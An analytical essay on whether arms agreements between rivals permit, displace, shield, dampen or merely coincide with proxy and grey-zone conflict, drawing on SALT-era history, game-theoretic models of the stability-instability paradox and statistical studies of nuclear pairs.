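# Proxy conflict, deniable attacks and rivalry in unregulated areas while arms agreements hold

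## What it means for rivalry to move outside an agreement

Rival states sometimes keep a limit on one kind of weapon while they fight each other elsewhere and by other means. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened on Ethiopia's side in its war with Somalia over the Ogaden desert, while Soviet and American negotiators were working on SALT II, the second round of talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVII, Part 1* covers the argument that followed in Washington. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought an arms agreement mattered far more than American frustration over the Soviet military presence in Africa. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, warned that an unanswered intervention would embolden Moscow to intervene again.

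They disagreed about policy and about what had caused the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia. Moscow may have felt freer to intervene because the talks made nuclear war look remote, or because it expected Washington to protect the talks. It may equally have had reasons unrelated to missiles. The same uncertainty applies to any limit between rivals, including limits that states or companies might place on AI development.

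### The terms

The standard definition of arms control comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints the passage. Schelling and Halperin held that military relations with a potential enemy contain "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict, since both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, reduce the cost and risk of the arms competition, and contain the violence if war comes. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, which need not mean fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article published in *Operations Research* at the time, left open whether the level of armament would fall at all.

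The definition also does not require the parties to stop competing. According to *Does Arms Control Have a Future?*, the Australian scholar Hedley Bull counted any military restraint between potential enemies for a common purpose as arms control, even while they pursued conflicting goals. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, treat this as one of the sharpest breaks with earlier thinking. Analysts had assumed that political tension must ease before serious agreements could follow, but the theorists of the early 1960s thought the fear of nuclear annihilation was strong enough to support agreements between states still in conflict, including armed conflict. The theory therefore roughly predicts that arms agreements and proxy wars can coexist, and their coexistence alone does not show whether one caused the other.

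The core domain is what an agreement limits, such as long-range missiles or the training of the most capable AI models. A peripheral domain is a place, weapon or method of rivalry that the agreement does not limit or that the parties cannot easily monitor. A domain can be peripheral to the agreement and still be of central importance to the people involved, as the Ogaden was to Ethiopians and Somalis.

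The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, because it must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* describes the usual Cold War deadlock on this point, in which Washington wanted inspection before disarmament and Moscow wanted the reverse. Agreements therefore tend to cover things that outsiders can count safely, and the activities left out are disproportionately hard to see. Some of the apparent shift of rivalry into hard-to-observe areas may simply reflect which activities agreements cover.

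Limits also differ in how binding they are. A moratorium suspends an activity by agreement or parallel declarations, usually without a binding treaty. A voluntary restraint is a limit that a state or company sets on itself and can lift without breaking a binding rule. Larsen and Wirtz include such steps in arms control and cite the reciprocal American and Soviet nuclear initiatives of 1991–1992, which needed no treaty. Another encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, rejects "unilateral arms control" as an oxymoron, though it accepts one-sided steps meant to draw a response. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in *World Politics*, avoids this dispute over terms by comparing unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as alternative strategies for the same end.

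States have sometimes shown mutual restraint on weapons without a formal agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report mainly about how AI developers can back up their claims, gives neutron bombs and debris-causing anti-satellite weapons as examples. It adds that states generally enforce even formal agreements through reciprocity. But whether a limit is formal probably still affects what happens outside it, because a state that finds a voluntary limit painful can simply lift it and so has less reason to look for a way around it.

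A proxy is a third party that a state arms, funds or directs to fight or attack on its behalf. Deniability is the ability to disown an action publicly, even when others are confident who did it. For example, Soviet pilots flew in the Korean War under Chinese and North Korean markings, and American officials knew. The grey zone is hostile action that a state deliberately keeps below the level of open war. RAND (2016), an American research organisation, described for the U.S. Army how rivals use "measures short of war" to exploit and stretch American strategic thresholds in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. These practices often go together, but a state can also fund a rebel army openly or send its own soldiers without insignia.

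### Escalating upward and sideways

A conflict escalates when at least one party believes that it has crossed an important threshold. Vertical escalation means using more force in the same fight, such as heavier weapons or attacks on kinds of targets that both sides had spared. Horizontal escalation extends the conflict to new places or means. The older usage was geographic. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration floated the idea of answering a Warsaw Pact attack on Western Europe with strikes on the Soviet Union or its allies in regions where American forces were stronger, such as Cuba or the Far East. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, uses the term more broadly for shifts in place, time or domain, so a cyberattack in reply to a naval blockade would also qualify.

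Peripheral escalation can be horizontal or vertical. A government that begins to arm rebels in a new country escalates horizontally. If it later gives the same rebels anti-aircraft missiles instead of rifles, it escalates vertically. Both steps count as peripheral escalation because both are outside the agreement.

Escalations are hard to count because the thresholds depend on how the parties perceive them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target on purely practical grounds, but Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. A count therefore depends partly on whose perceptions the researcher adopts. Arms deliveries, troop numbers and deaths are safer but cruder measures.

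### Cheating, old rivalry and the permitted weapon

Cheating breaks the agreement's own terms. The Soviet Union, for example, violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and admitted this in 1989. The extreme form of cheating is breakout, in which a party quickly or secretly resumes the restricted activity and gains a lead before others can respond. Better inspection helps against cheating, but peripheral escalation needs a different remedy. Inspecting missile silos could not have revealed a violation in the Ogaden, because the talks had never covered it.

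Rivalry that predates an arms agreement is easy to mistake for an effect of it. Moscow and Washington backed opposite sides in Korea in 1950, thirteen years before their first treaty limiting nuclear tests. The proxy wars of the 1970s took place while arms agreements were in force, but that timing alone does not show that arms control caused them. Rivalry has moved outside an agreement only if the rivals' behavior has changed from what it was before, in amount, kind or place.

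Both distinctions are harder to apply when an agreement permits a weapon that defeats the agreement's purpose. In 1972 the superpowers signed an interim agreement, meant to slow the arms race, that froze their numbers of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. It did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Both sides went on to fit single missiles with several warheads, each able to strike a separate target, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the freeze.

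No party violated the text of the agreement. The text is a better test than purpose, because the parties had different purposes and a test based on purpose would let each denounce any unwelcome weapon as a violation. Judged by the text, the number of warheads per missile belonged to a peripheral domain, even though the agreement counted the launchers for those same missiles.

Much of the build-up came from rivalry that predated the freeze. The United States had put its first missiles of this type into service in 1970, two years before the signing. The Soviet Union first flew its own in 1973, but its designers had started earlier. The agreement is therefore responsible only for whatever growth it added by leaving extra warheads as the obvious way to expand. Arms Control Wonk also quotes a test from the strategist Donald Brennan, that control measures should reduce the hazards of existing armament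 policies by more than the risk the measures themselves introduce. Any additional danger from permitted substitutes counts as a risk of that kind.

### Five possible relations

An agreement has a permissive effect if peripheral conflict rises because the parties no longer fear that it will lead to disaster in the core domain. A similar idea in the study of nuclear deterrence is the stability-instability paradox, the claim that the safer two nuclear powers are from nuclear war, the more freely they fight at lower levels. Arsenals can produce that safety without a treaty, so an agreement has a permissive effect only to the extent that it makes the parties feel safer than their weapons already did.

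Displacement occurs when states shift effort into a peripheral domain because the core domain is limited. *Arms Control and Arms Race* explains that money a state does not spend on the limited weapons can go to other means of security or to welfare. The money need not go to arms, but alliance politics can encourage military spending, since American governments often had to reassure allies with new military technology while negotiating limits with Moscow.

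With shielding, a party leaves peripheral misconduct unpunished because punishing it might endanger the agreement. Vance's position comes close to this, although he did protest. *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, includes the record of a February 1978 meeting at which he asked for the prompt withdrawal of all foreign troops from Ethiopia and Somalia. SALT was on the agenda of the same meeting. A protest that carries no penalty is compatible with shielding. Brzezinski, in his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* to Carter, wanted envoys to talk toughly to Moscow about its "African adventures" and what they implied for SALT, which would have put the agreement at stake.

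The agreement may also have played no part in the peripheral conflict. In a common-cause relation, the same rivalry produces both. States in intense competition have equally strong reasons to limit its most dangerous part and to contest the rest. An analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the U.S.-Russian record concluded that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones, so an agreement is poor evidence that a rivalry has cooled. Local events can also start a peripheral conflict independently of arms control. TIME's *Cy vs. Zbig* reports Vance's point that Ethiopia had asked for help against a Somali invasion. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Brzezinski much the same, and although he had an obvious interest in saying so, Somalia had in fact invaded.

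Dampening is the opposite effect, in which the agreement reduces peripheral conflict because the parties have more to lose or better channels for talks. Larsen and Wirtz suggest that negotiating itself may improve communication and reduce hostility. The Carter administration was counting on the Soviets having more to lose. According to the U.S. State Department volume, it hoped to use the prospect of arms control as leverage over Soviet conduct, and it saw the intervention in the Horn of Africa as a sign that détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, was failing.

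The five relations predict different patterns:

| Relation | Timing | Who escalates | When the agreement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive effect | Peripheral conflict rises once the parties trust the limit to hold | The party that fear of disaster had held back most | Fear returns and peripheral conflict falls |
| Displacement | Peripheral effort rises when the limit starts to bind, or just before | The party that the limit stops from building more, mainly in substitutes for the limited activity | Effort flows back to the core domain |
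| Shielding | Penalties soften near signature, ratification or renewal, and misconduct follows | The party with less to lose if the agreement collapses | The injured party punishes more, perhaps for old offences too |
| Common cause | Peripheral conflict follows the general level of tension, with no break at signature | Either party, much as before; similar rivals without an agreement behave alike | The ending itself changes nothing |
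| Dampening | Peripheral conflict falls after signature, or while talks promise further gains | The party that values the agreement least; the other holds back | Peripheral conflict rises |

Timing alone will rarely show which explanation is right, since permissive effects, displacement and shielding would all lead to more peripheral conflict while the agreement lasts. How tightly the limit binds helps to separate them. A ceiling far above anything either side planned to build should displace nothing, but it might still reassure both sides and so have a permissive effect. Archives also help, because shielding should leave advice in the injured party's files to respond softly for the agreement's sake. Evidence of a permissive effect would be in the other side's files, as reasoning that an intervention no longer carries much risk of nuclear war.

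What happens when an agreement ends can mislead, even though it looks like the cleanest test. Brzezinski later claimed that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", and Woodroofe starts her history of the conflict, *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden*, from that line. If he was right, the peripheral conflict undermined the agreement. More generally, a surge of tension can both end an agreement and feed proxy wars. Peripheral conflict will then be higher after the limit lapses than before, as dampening predicts, even though the agreement had restrained nobody. The order of events helps somewhat, because under common cause the rise should begin before the lapse. Agreements that expire on a fixed date or end because of a domestic quarrel are better evidence than those that end in a crisis, though even then the parties usually see the end coming and adjust early.

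Several relations can also operate at once. A permissive effect and a dampening effect of similar size would leave total peripheral conflict flat, which looks the same as common cause, and only a breakdown by party and theatre could distinguish them. Proxies complicate that breakdown because they have their own aims and sponsors cannot always control them. A proxy may step up its attacks in a month when its sponsor wanted quiet. The sponsor's decisions on money, weapons and orders are therefore better evidence of who is escalating than the course of the fighting.

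## Nuclear stability and lower-level conflict: the models and the statistics

The claim that safety from a great war frees rivals to fight small ones is almost as old as the hydrogen bomb. It was originally about nuclear weapons, not treaties, and scholars have mostly modelled and tested it in that form. Their work is the most developed evidence on whether this effect exists, but applying it to arms agreements requires a further inference.

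### From Liddell Hart to Jervis

In the mid-1950s the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that, to the extent the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it raised the chance of "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* (Krepon) dates the passage to 1954, while *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) dates the idea to 1956. The Eisenhower administration was then threatening massive retaliation, a large nuclear response to aggression, partly to deter such limited wars. The threat became less credible because the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that Moscow still had "a range of minor ventures" it could undertake with impunity.

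Snyder returned to the idea in a 1965 essay on the balance of power and the balance of terror. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) cites that essay as the original discussion of the stability-instability paradox, though Snyder did not use that name. Robert Jervis summarized the claim in 1984, writing that the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

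In this literature, a nuclear balance is stable when neither side could gain by striking first, usually because each has a secure second-strike capability, meaning enough of its weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Kroenig and Trager separate the claim about stability from three others that sometimes go by the same name: that acquiring nuclear weapons for the first time leads to more conventional conflict, that enlarging existing arsenals does, and that nuclear instability causes conventional wars. The distinction matters because most of the statistical studies compare states that have the bomb with states that don't, whereas Kroenig and Trager compare more and less stable pairs of nuclear states.

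If a stable nuclear balance made a Soviet invasion of Western Europe safer for Moscow, as the argument held, then the West could deter an invasion by making the balance less stable. This was an awkward conclusion, but many American strategists called for steps in that direction. They avoided the word "destabilise" and talked about "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

India and Pakistan are the usual example today. Sood (2026) recounts that they fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and that both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought a limited war in the high mountains of Kashmir, the Kargil conflict, in 1999, and had militarised crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. An Indian government committee that reviewed Kargil asked whether the 1998 tests had ruled out a major conventional war. It answered "Possibly not", and added that any such protection held only up to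 a threshold and that Pakistan had exploited this margin.

The sequence fits the paradox fairly well, but India and Pakistan had already fought three wars without nuclear weapons, two of them over Kashmir. Krepon observes that Pakistan's support for militants there coincided with its covert acquisition of a nuclear capability, but he also traces India's difficulties in Kashmir to poor governance and local grievances. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, had predicted that mutual deterrence would make conventional war less likely. After Kargil, the Indian strategist V. R. Raghavan concluded that Pakistan had used nuclear deterrence to support aggression. Both could be right, since Sundarji was thinking of large wars and Raghavan of a small one.

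NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes that many analysts also see the paradox, or think it likely to arise, between NATO and Russia, between the United States and China, and on the Korean peninsula. In its view, the underlying question of whether strategic stability is always good remains unanswered.

### The Kroenig–Trager model

Kroenig and Trager turned the argument into a game between two states that dispute some good, such as territory. The good is represented as a line from 0 to 1. State 1's present share is the status quo, q, and State 2 holds 1 − q. If the two fight a conventional war, State 1 wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The war also causes losses of c1 to State 1 and c2 to State 2. A conventional war is therefore worth p − c1 to State 1 on average, and 1 − p − c2 to State 2.

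The two costs are set at random before either state moves, and both states see them. A state with a low cost is resolute. State 1 first decides whether to start a conventional war. If it declines, State 2 gets the same choice. Once a war begins, both states decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The nuclear stage depends on b1 and b2, each side's chance of winning a nuclear war if it strikes first. A state's b is high if it could destroy most of its enemy's arsenal on the ground and low if the enemy could still retaliate, so a balance is stable when both numbers are low. The striker's losses also shrink as b rises. For State 1, a first strike is worth b1 − C(1 − b1), where C is the loss from a nuclear war.

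Each state prefers launching a nuclear strike first to striking simultaneously, and prefers either to absorbing a first strike. So if State 2 expects State 1 to launch, it launches too, even if its arsenal is much weaker. A war stays conventional only if both states prefer conventional fighting to striking first. Both know the costs, so they know before the war starts whether this condition holds. If it doesn't, neither starts a war, because both prefer the status quo to a nuclear exchange. If it does, war begins whenever one side expects to gain from it.

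In a hypothetical example, State 1 holds 40% of the good (q = 0.4) but would win a conventional war 70% of the time (p = 0.7). Each side's conventional cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its nuclear cost is 2. The value of b1 is 0.55.

State 1 gains from a conventional war when its cost is below 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which happens 30% of the time. It never wants a nuclear war, because a first strike is worth 0.55 − 2 × 0.45 = −0.35 to it, which is less than the −0.3 it gets from even the costliest conventional war.

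For State 2, a first strike is worth b2 − 2(1 − b2), or 3·b2 − 2, and a conventional war is worth 0.3 − c2. State 2 prefers to keep the war conventional when c2 is below 2.3 − 3·b2. War requires State 1 to want it and State 2 to keep it conventional, so its probability is 0.3 × (2.3 − 3·b2), or zero when the bracket is negative.

| State 2's chance of winning by striking first (b2) | Value of a first strike to State 2 | Chance that State 2 would keep a war conventional | Probability of conventional war |
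|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.35 | 65% | 19.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a first strike is worth 0.40 to State 2, while even a costless conventional war would be worth only 0.30. State 1 can see that any war would turn nuclear, so it accepts its 40%. The table shows the paradox when read from bottom to top. As State 2 loses its ability to win by striking first, nuclear stability increases and conventional war becomes more likely.

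State 1's own first-strike capability matters much less. In this example, b1 could rise from 0.55 to 0.8 without changing any figure in the last column, because State 1 starts a war only when its costs are so low that conventional fighting is clearly its better option. The satisfied state's temptation to strike first is what restrains the dissatisfied state here. Kroenig and Trager show more generally that once the dissatisfied state's first-strike incentive is low enough, lowering it further has no effect.

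The result depends on some strong assumptions. The game has another equilibrium, in which each side expects a nuclear attack after any challenge, so the status quo always survives. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought many low-level conflicts, which is a fair reason but comes from outside the model. In the equilibrium they keep, nuclear war never happens. Whenever a war starts, both sides correctly know it will stay conventional, so the 19.5% in the first row is the chance of a war with no nuclear danger in it. No government has ever had that assurance. Pakistan had to guess at the Kargil committee's "threshold", and Kapur stresses that the probability of escalation is a matter of decision-makers' perceptions, which can change.

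### When danger makes limited conflict more useful

Kroenig and Trager concede that the paradox can reverse if nuclear war starts by chance, though they think such cases are the exception. If any fighting carries some risk of a nuclear exchange nobody ordered, a state with superior conventional forces may hold back from pressing its advantage. A weaker state that expects this may be more willing to start a fight, so greater nuclear instability produces more conventional conflict.

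*Conventional Options Theory in the New Nuclear Era* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) describes a school of thought in which conventional forces mainly serve to manipulate the risk of nuclear escalation, since a state losing on the battlefield could always escalate. The school descends from the work of Thomas Schelling, who asked how a state could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. He answered that it could not credibly threaten to start one deliberately, but it could take steps that raised the chance of events getting out of control.

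Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run in order to prevail. To take an invented example, suppose prevailing is worth 10 to a state, backing down is worth 0 and a nuclear exchange is worth −990. At a 1% risk the state expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0, the same as backing down, so its resolve is 1%. In his model of a crisis, each side raises the shared risk until one finds it intolerable or they lose control of events. If both knew which side was more resolute, the less resolute one would never start a crisis, so crises occur only when the balance of resolve is uncertain.

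Schelling wrote in 1966 that a main consequence of limited war, and potentially a main purpose, is to raise the risk of a larger war. A fight without that risk would put less pressure on the other side. The Kroenig–Trager model doesn't include this use of limited fighting.

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added military strength to the contest. A challenger that uses more force improves its military position but also increases the danger of escalation. Powell calls the strategic balance less stable when this trade-off is sharper. He finds that a less stable balance makes highly violent conflict less likely and lower-level conflict more likely. Kroenig and Trager predict the opposite for lower-level conflict.

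Part of the disagreement comes from how the two models represent force. State 1 in the Kroenig–Trager game either fights a conventional war or doesn't. Powell's challenger chooses how hard to fight, so when force becomes more dangerous, a state that would have launched a large attack may launch a small one instead. An agreement that reduced nuclear danger could therefore lead to fewer small conflicts and more large ones. A researcher who counted incidents without measuring their size might conclude that the agreement had calmed the rivalry.

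Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, qualifies Powell by making nuclear risk depend on how long a war lasts. In the model, a defender chooses the strength of its conventional force, a challenger decides whether to try to take an asset, and the defender then decides whether to fight for it. If they fight, the war can end at any moment in a conventional victory or an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for a nuclear accident.

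In this model, deterrence requires the defender to be strong enough that it is willing to fight and that the challenger would be worse off fighting. Let v be the value of the asset, c the running cost of war, N the loss from a nuclear exchange, n the rate at which such exchanges occur during fighting, and α a number that rises as conventional wars end faster. If these are the same for both sides, the defender is willing to fight when its chance of winning is at least 1 − αv/(c + nN). If the challenger expects the defender to fight, it stays away when the defender's chance of winning is at least αv/(c + nN). A higher n raises the chance of winning the defender needs before it will fight, and lowers the chance that is enough to keep the challenger away.

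In a second illustration, with α = 1, c = 2 and N = 100, nuclear risk makes deterrence easier for an important asset and harder for an unimportant one. For an asset worth 1.4 to each side, the defender needs a 70% chance of winning to deter a challenge when there is no nuclear risk, but only 56% when n is 0.005. For an asset worth 0.8 to each, the same increase in risk raises the requirement from 60% to 68%, because deterrence now depends on the defender's willingness to fight. If an army of that strength costs more than the asset is worth, the defender lets the challenger take it without a war.

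In Schram's model, nuclear risk reduces the number of wars but can increase the number of successful challenges over assets that neither side values highly. He suggests that this could describe Cold War contests in Latin America, Africa and Asia, in contrast to West Germany, which both superpowers valued highly. The model also implies that a safer nuclear balance would mean more wars overall but fewer unopposed seizures of low-value assets.

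Schram also finds that nuclear risk can lead a state that expects to fight to use more force rather than show restraint, because it gives the state a reason to finish quickly. He cites Hungary, where 30,000 Soviet troops invaded in November 1956 and defeated the revolution eight days later. He thinks Powell's model of restraint can explain Kargil but not this case.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) concludes that both camps have merit. A nuclear power can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional success, but it has to hold back its own forces, which makes winning harder. The target can further reduce the opportunity for coercion by adopting a posture that makes early nuclear escalation more likely. Together, the models don't settle whether nuclear safety increases lower-level conflict. The answer depends on whether nuclear war would come by choice or by accident,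 whether states can vary the force they use, and how much each side wants what they are fighting over.

### The statistical tests

Most of the tests use one observation for each pair of states in each year. The usual outcome is a militarised interstate dispute, which can range from threats and shows of force to war. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs in which neither, one or both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and war were more likely. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply, but the states took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus read this combination as support for the stability-instability paradox.

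Earlier work had implied that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-ran that analysis and found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect several million times over. The historical record is too small to support an estimate as large as 2.7 million. Kroenig and Trager count only 624 pair-years among nuclear states between 1950 and 1992. Even if none of those years had seen a war and each were independent of the others, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that a pair's yearly risk of war was below about half a percent.

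Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid war with each other, including the damage any great-power war would do and the distance between most of them. Nuclear pairs were also not significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. In a London School of Economics blog post on the replication, Bell and Miller explain that the apparent support for the paradox fades once the analysis accounts for how often each pair fought before it had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, fought three wars before they had nuclear weapons, and a study that ignores those wars will attribute to the weapons hostility that already existed.

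A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the effect is zero. Few states have ever had nuclear weapons, so a statistical test could easily miss a modest permissive effect. Still, the broad comparison between nuclear and other pairs of states provides little evidence for the stability-instability paradox.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but no more war, when only one state in a pair had the bomb. They attributed this to states expanding their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and getting into disputes with new adversaries. They saw little sign of states using the bomb as a shield for attacks on stronger old enemies.

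Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, disputes even the finding that nuclear-armed states start more fights. He shows that it relies heavily on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them in one regression, which treats quite different pairs as comparable. With methods that allow for those differences, the emboldening effect is much less robust, and other states appear less likely to target nuclear-armed states in disputes. His criticism is of that finding, so it doesn't support the separate claim that two nuclear states fight each other more at low levels.

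Kroenig and Trager's draft, dated October 2015, comes closer to the paradox as Snyder and Jervis stated it, because it compares only pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons. They call a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which they judge mainly by whether its missiles or bombers could cover the distance between the capitals. They count disputes in 32 of 306 pair-years for stable pairs (10%) and 14 of 318 for unstable pairs (4%). By a standard test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 0.004, but the test treats successive years of the same rivalry as independent.

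The draft also reports that moving from instability to stability is associated with a 952% increase in the probability of a dispute. Kroenig and Trager calculated this from a regression that controls for trade, distance, democracy and conventional strength, with all of these set to their average values. The predicted yearly probability was 0.0005, or one in 2,000, for an unstable pair and 0.005, or one in 200, for a stable pair. That is about a tenfold increase, but it amounts to less than half a percentage point a year.

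Both predictions are far below the observed rates of 4% and 10%, probably because a pair with average values on every variable resembles none of the pairs that had disputes. The ratio also depends on the starting probability. For a pair with a 10% yearly chance of a dispute, the same regression coefficient would raise that chance to about 41%, a fourfold increase. The observed rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

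Both predictions are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from less than one in a billion to 4 in 1,000 for the unstable pair, and from less than one in a million to 34 in 1,000 for the stable pair. The regression result is statistically significant, and the overlap between these intervals does not by itself overturn it, because errors in the two predictions can move together. But the size of the increase is poorly estimated and could be far smaller or far larger than 952%.

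The coding raises other doubts. Kroenig and Trager judge that China could not reach the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons until 1975, so the Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 falls in an unstable year. India and Pakistan, the standard example of the paradox, enter the sample only in 1990, and it ends in 1992. Britain and the United States count as a stable pair from 1955 because each could strike the other, although neither was deterring the other. The regressions do not control for alliances because one alliance category perfectly predicted the absence of disputes. The outcome variable records only whether a dispute occurred, so a threat counts the same as a war, and the data cannot be used to test Powell's claim about levels of violence.

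Kroenig and Trager considered that hostile pairs of states might both fight more and build more secure arsenals. They found no variable that would cleanly isolate the effect of stability, so they tried two indirect checks. One added an estimate of how likely each pair was to become stable, given the two states' overall capabilities. The other dropped the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani pairs. The association held in both. The first check is weak because national capabilities are a poor guide to mutual hostility, which is the concern here. The second is more persuasive and suggests that the Cold War alone did not produce the result.

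All of these tests can miss indirect conflict, and proxy wars most of all, because two rivals that arm opposite sides in someone else's war may never have a direct dispute that enters the data. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that this omission explains the mixed results of earlier studies. They added an indicator for indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, which draws on the article, indirect conflict covers proxy warfare, help for other countries' forces, covert action and cyber operations.

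This is probably the best statistical evidence for the pattern of nuclear peace and proxy war. It is compatible with Bell and Miller's finding of no significant difference in low-level conflict if rivals shifted from direct disputes to indirect ones. It is harder to say how much of the pattern nuclear weapons cause. Most states with the money and reach to sponsor a war on another continent have nuclear weapons, and the superpowers would surely have backed opposing sides in some wars without them.

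### Limited aggression as a sign of deterrence

Low-level conflict looks like a failure of deterrence if the alternative was peace, but like a partial success if the alternative was an invasion. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to separate two reasons why a capable state might fight below the level of open war. Grey-zone methods such as sabotage, unmarked troops or cyberattacks may be the most efficient way to get what it wants. Or the state may prefer a heavier attack but hold back because the defender might respond with war.

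The two cases look the same from outside until the defender becomes more willing to go to war. A challenger that chose limited methods for efficiency will then carry on as before, while one that was already holding back will hold back further.

Suppose an invasion would be worth 6 to the challenger if nobody intervened, and a grey-zone campaign would be worth 3. If the challenger expects no intervention, it invades. If there is a 50% chance that the defender's allies will intervene and impose a loss of 8, the invasion is worth only 6 − (0.5 × 8) = 2, so the challenger chooses the grey-zone campaign. Observers then see a grey-zone conflict because the threat of intervention deterred an invasion.

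In the same example, a better defence can backfire. If the defender gets good at stopping sabotage and infiltration, so that the grey-zone campaign is worth only 1 to the challenger, the challenger again prefers invading, which is worth 2. To prevent this, the defender also needs a stronger threat of war. An 80% chance of intervention would reduce the value of invading to −0.4.

Gannon and colleagues tested the argument on Russia, using a dataset of 82 interventions between 1994 and 2018. In their summary for E-International Relations, they report that Russian grey-zone intervention was less intense against NATO members. Russia might use special operations where the deterrent threat was weak, but it shifted to cyberattacks or attempts at election interference where the threat was strong. In the published article, they claim only that NATO's threat restrained Russia "in part".

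Gannon and colleagues also compare three cases. Estonia had been in NATO for three years when Russia flooded its websites with traffic in 2007, after the removal of a Soviet-era statue. Georgia had only a loose promise of future membership in 2008, when Russia openly sent in massed conventional forces. They place Ukraine after 2014 between the two, with NATO uncommitted but more interested than it had been in Georgia. They point out that if Russia had based its use of force only on how much it had at stake, it should have used more in Ukraine, where it wanted the naval port of Sevastopol, than in Georgia.

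The comparison between Estonia and the other two is convincing, but placing Ukraine in the middle is more debatable, since Russia seized Crimea outright and then backed a war in eastern Ukraine for years. A dataset of interventions can show how hard Russia hit a target, but is less useful for measuring how often it chose not to intervene. Countries where Russia had the most at stake, or where it already had troops and separatist allies, may also have found it hardest to join NATO. If so, Russia would have treated members more gently even if the alliance had not deterred it.

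Gannon and colleagues warned that Ukraine was getting better at countering grey-zone attacks without getting any firmer commitment from NATO, and that Moscow might therefore consider escalating. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 fits that warning, but one case can't confirm the model, and Russian aims in Ukraine went well beyond anything the grey-zone campaign could have delivered.

Gannon and colleagues agree with Liddell Hart and Snyder that fear of escalation limits the use of force, but they differ about what to compare limited conflict with. For a study of agreements, this means that an increase in peripheral conflict is not always a change for the worse. If a limit in the core domain led a rival to support a rebel group instead of carrying out a planned invasion, the number of proxy wars would rise while total violence fell.

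### From arsenals to agreements

These studies measure which states have nuclear weapons, whether each side could strike the other, or how likely an alliance is to fight. None of these measures includes arms agreements. To apply the results to agreements, one has to assume that an agreement adds to the reassurance governments already get from their weapons, and by enough to change what they dare to do elsewhere.

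The timing of the superpowers' treaties is a problem for this premise. On Kroenig and Trager's main measure, the American-Soviet balance was stable from 1956, when Soviet forces first had the range to reach the United States. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came seven years later. If mutual reach was enough to make peripheral wars seem safe, they seemed safe before there was any agreement, and the treaties of 1963 and 1972 could add little. Treaties could matter more under other measures. Under one of Kroenig and Trager's alternatives, a pair is unstable if one side holds at least 75% of the warheads, so a limit that preserved a rough balance would help keep the pair stable.

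The effect of an agreement also depends on which capability it limits. In the worked example, lowering b2 from 0.7 to 0.55 would raise the probability of conventional war from 6% to 19.5%, while lowering b1 from 0.8 to 0.55 would change nothing. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a good candidate for a stabilising agreement, because defences threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. The freeze on launchers signed the same year is a weaker candidate, because warhead numbers kept rising.

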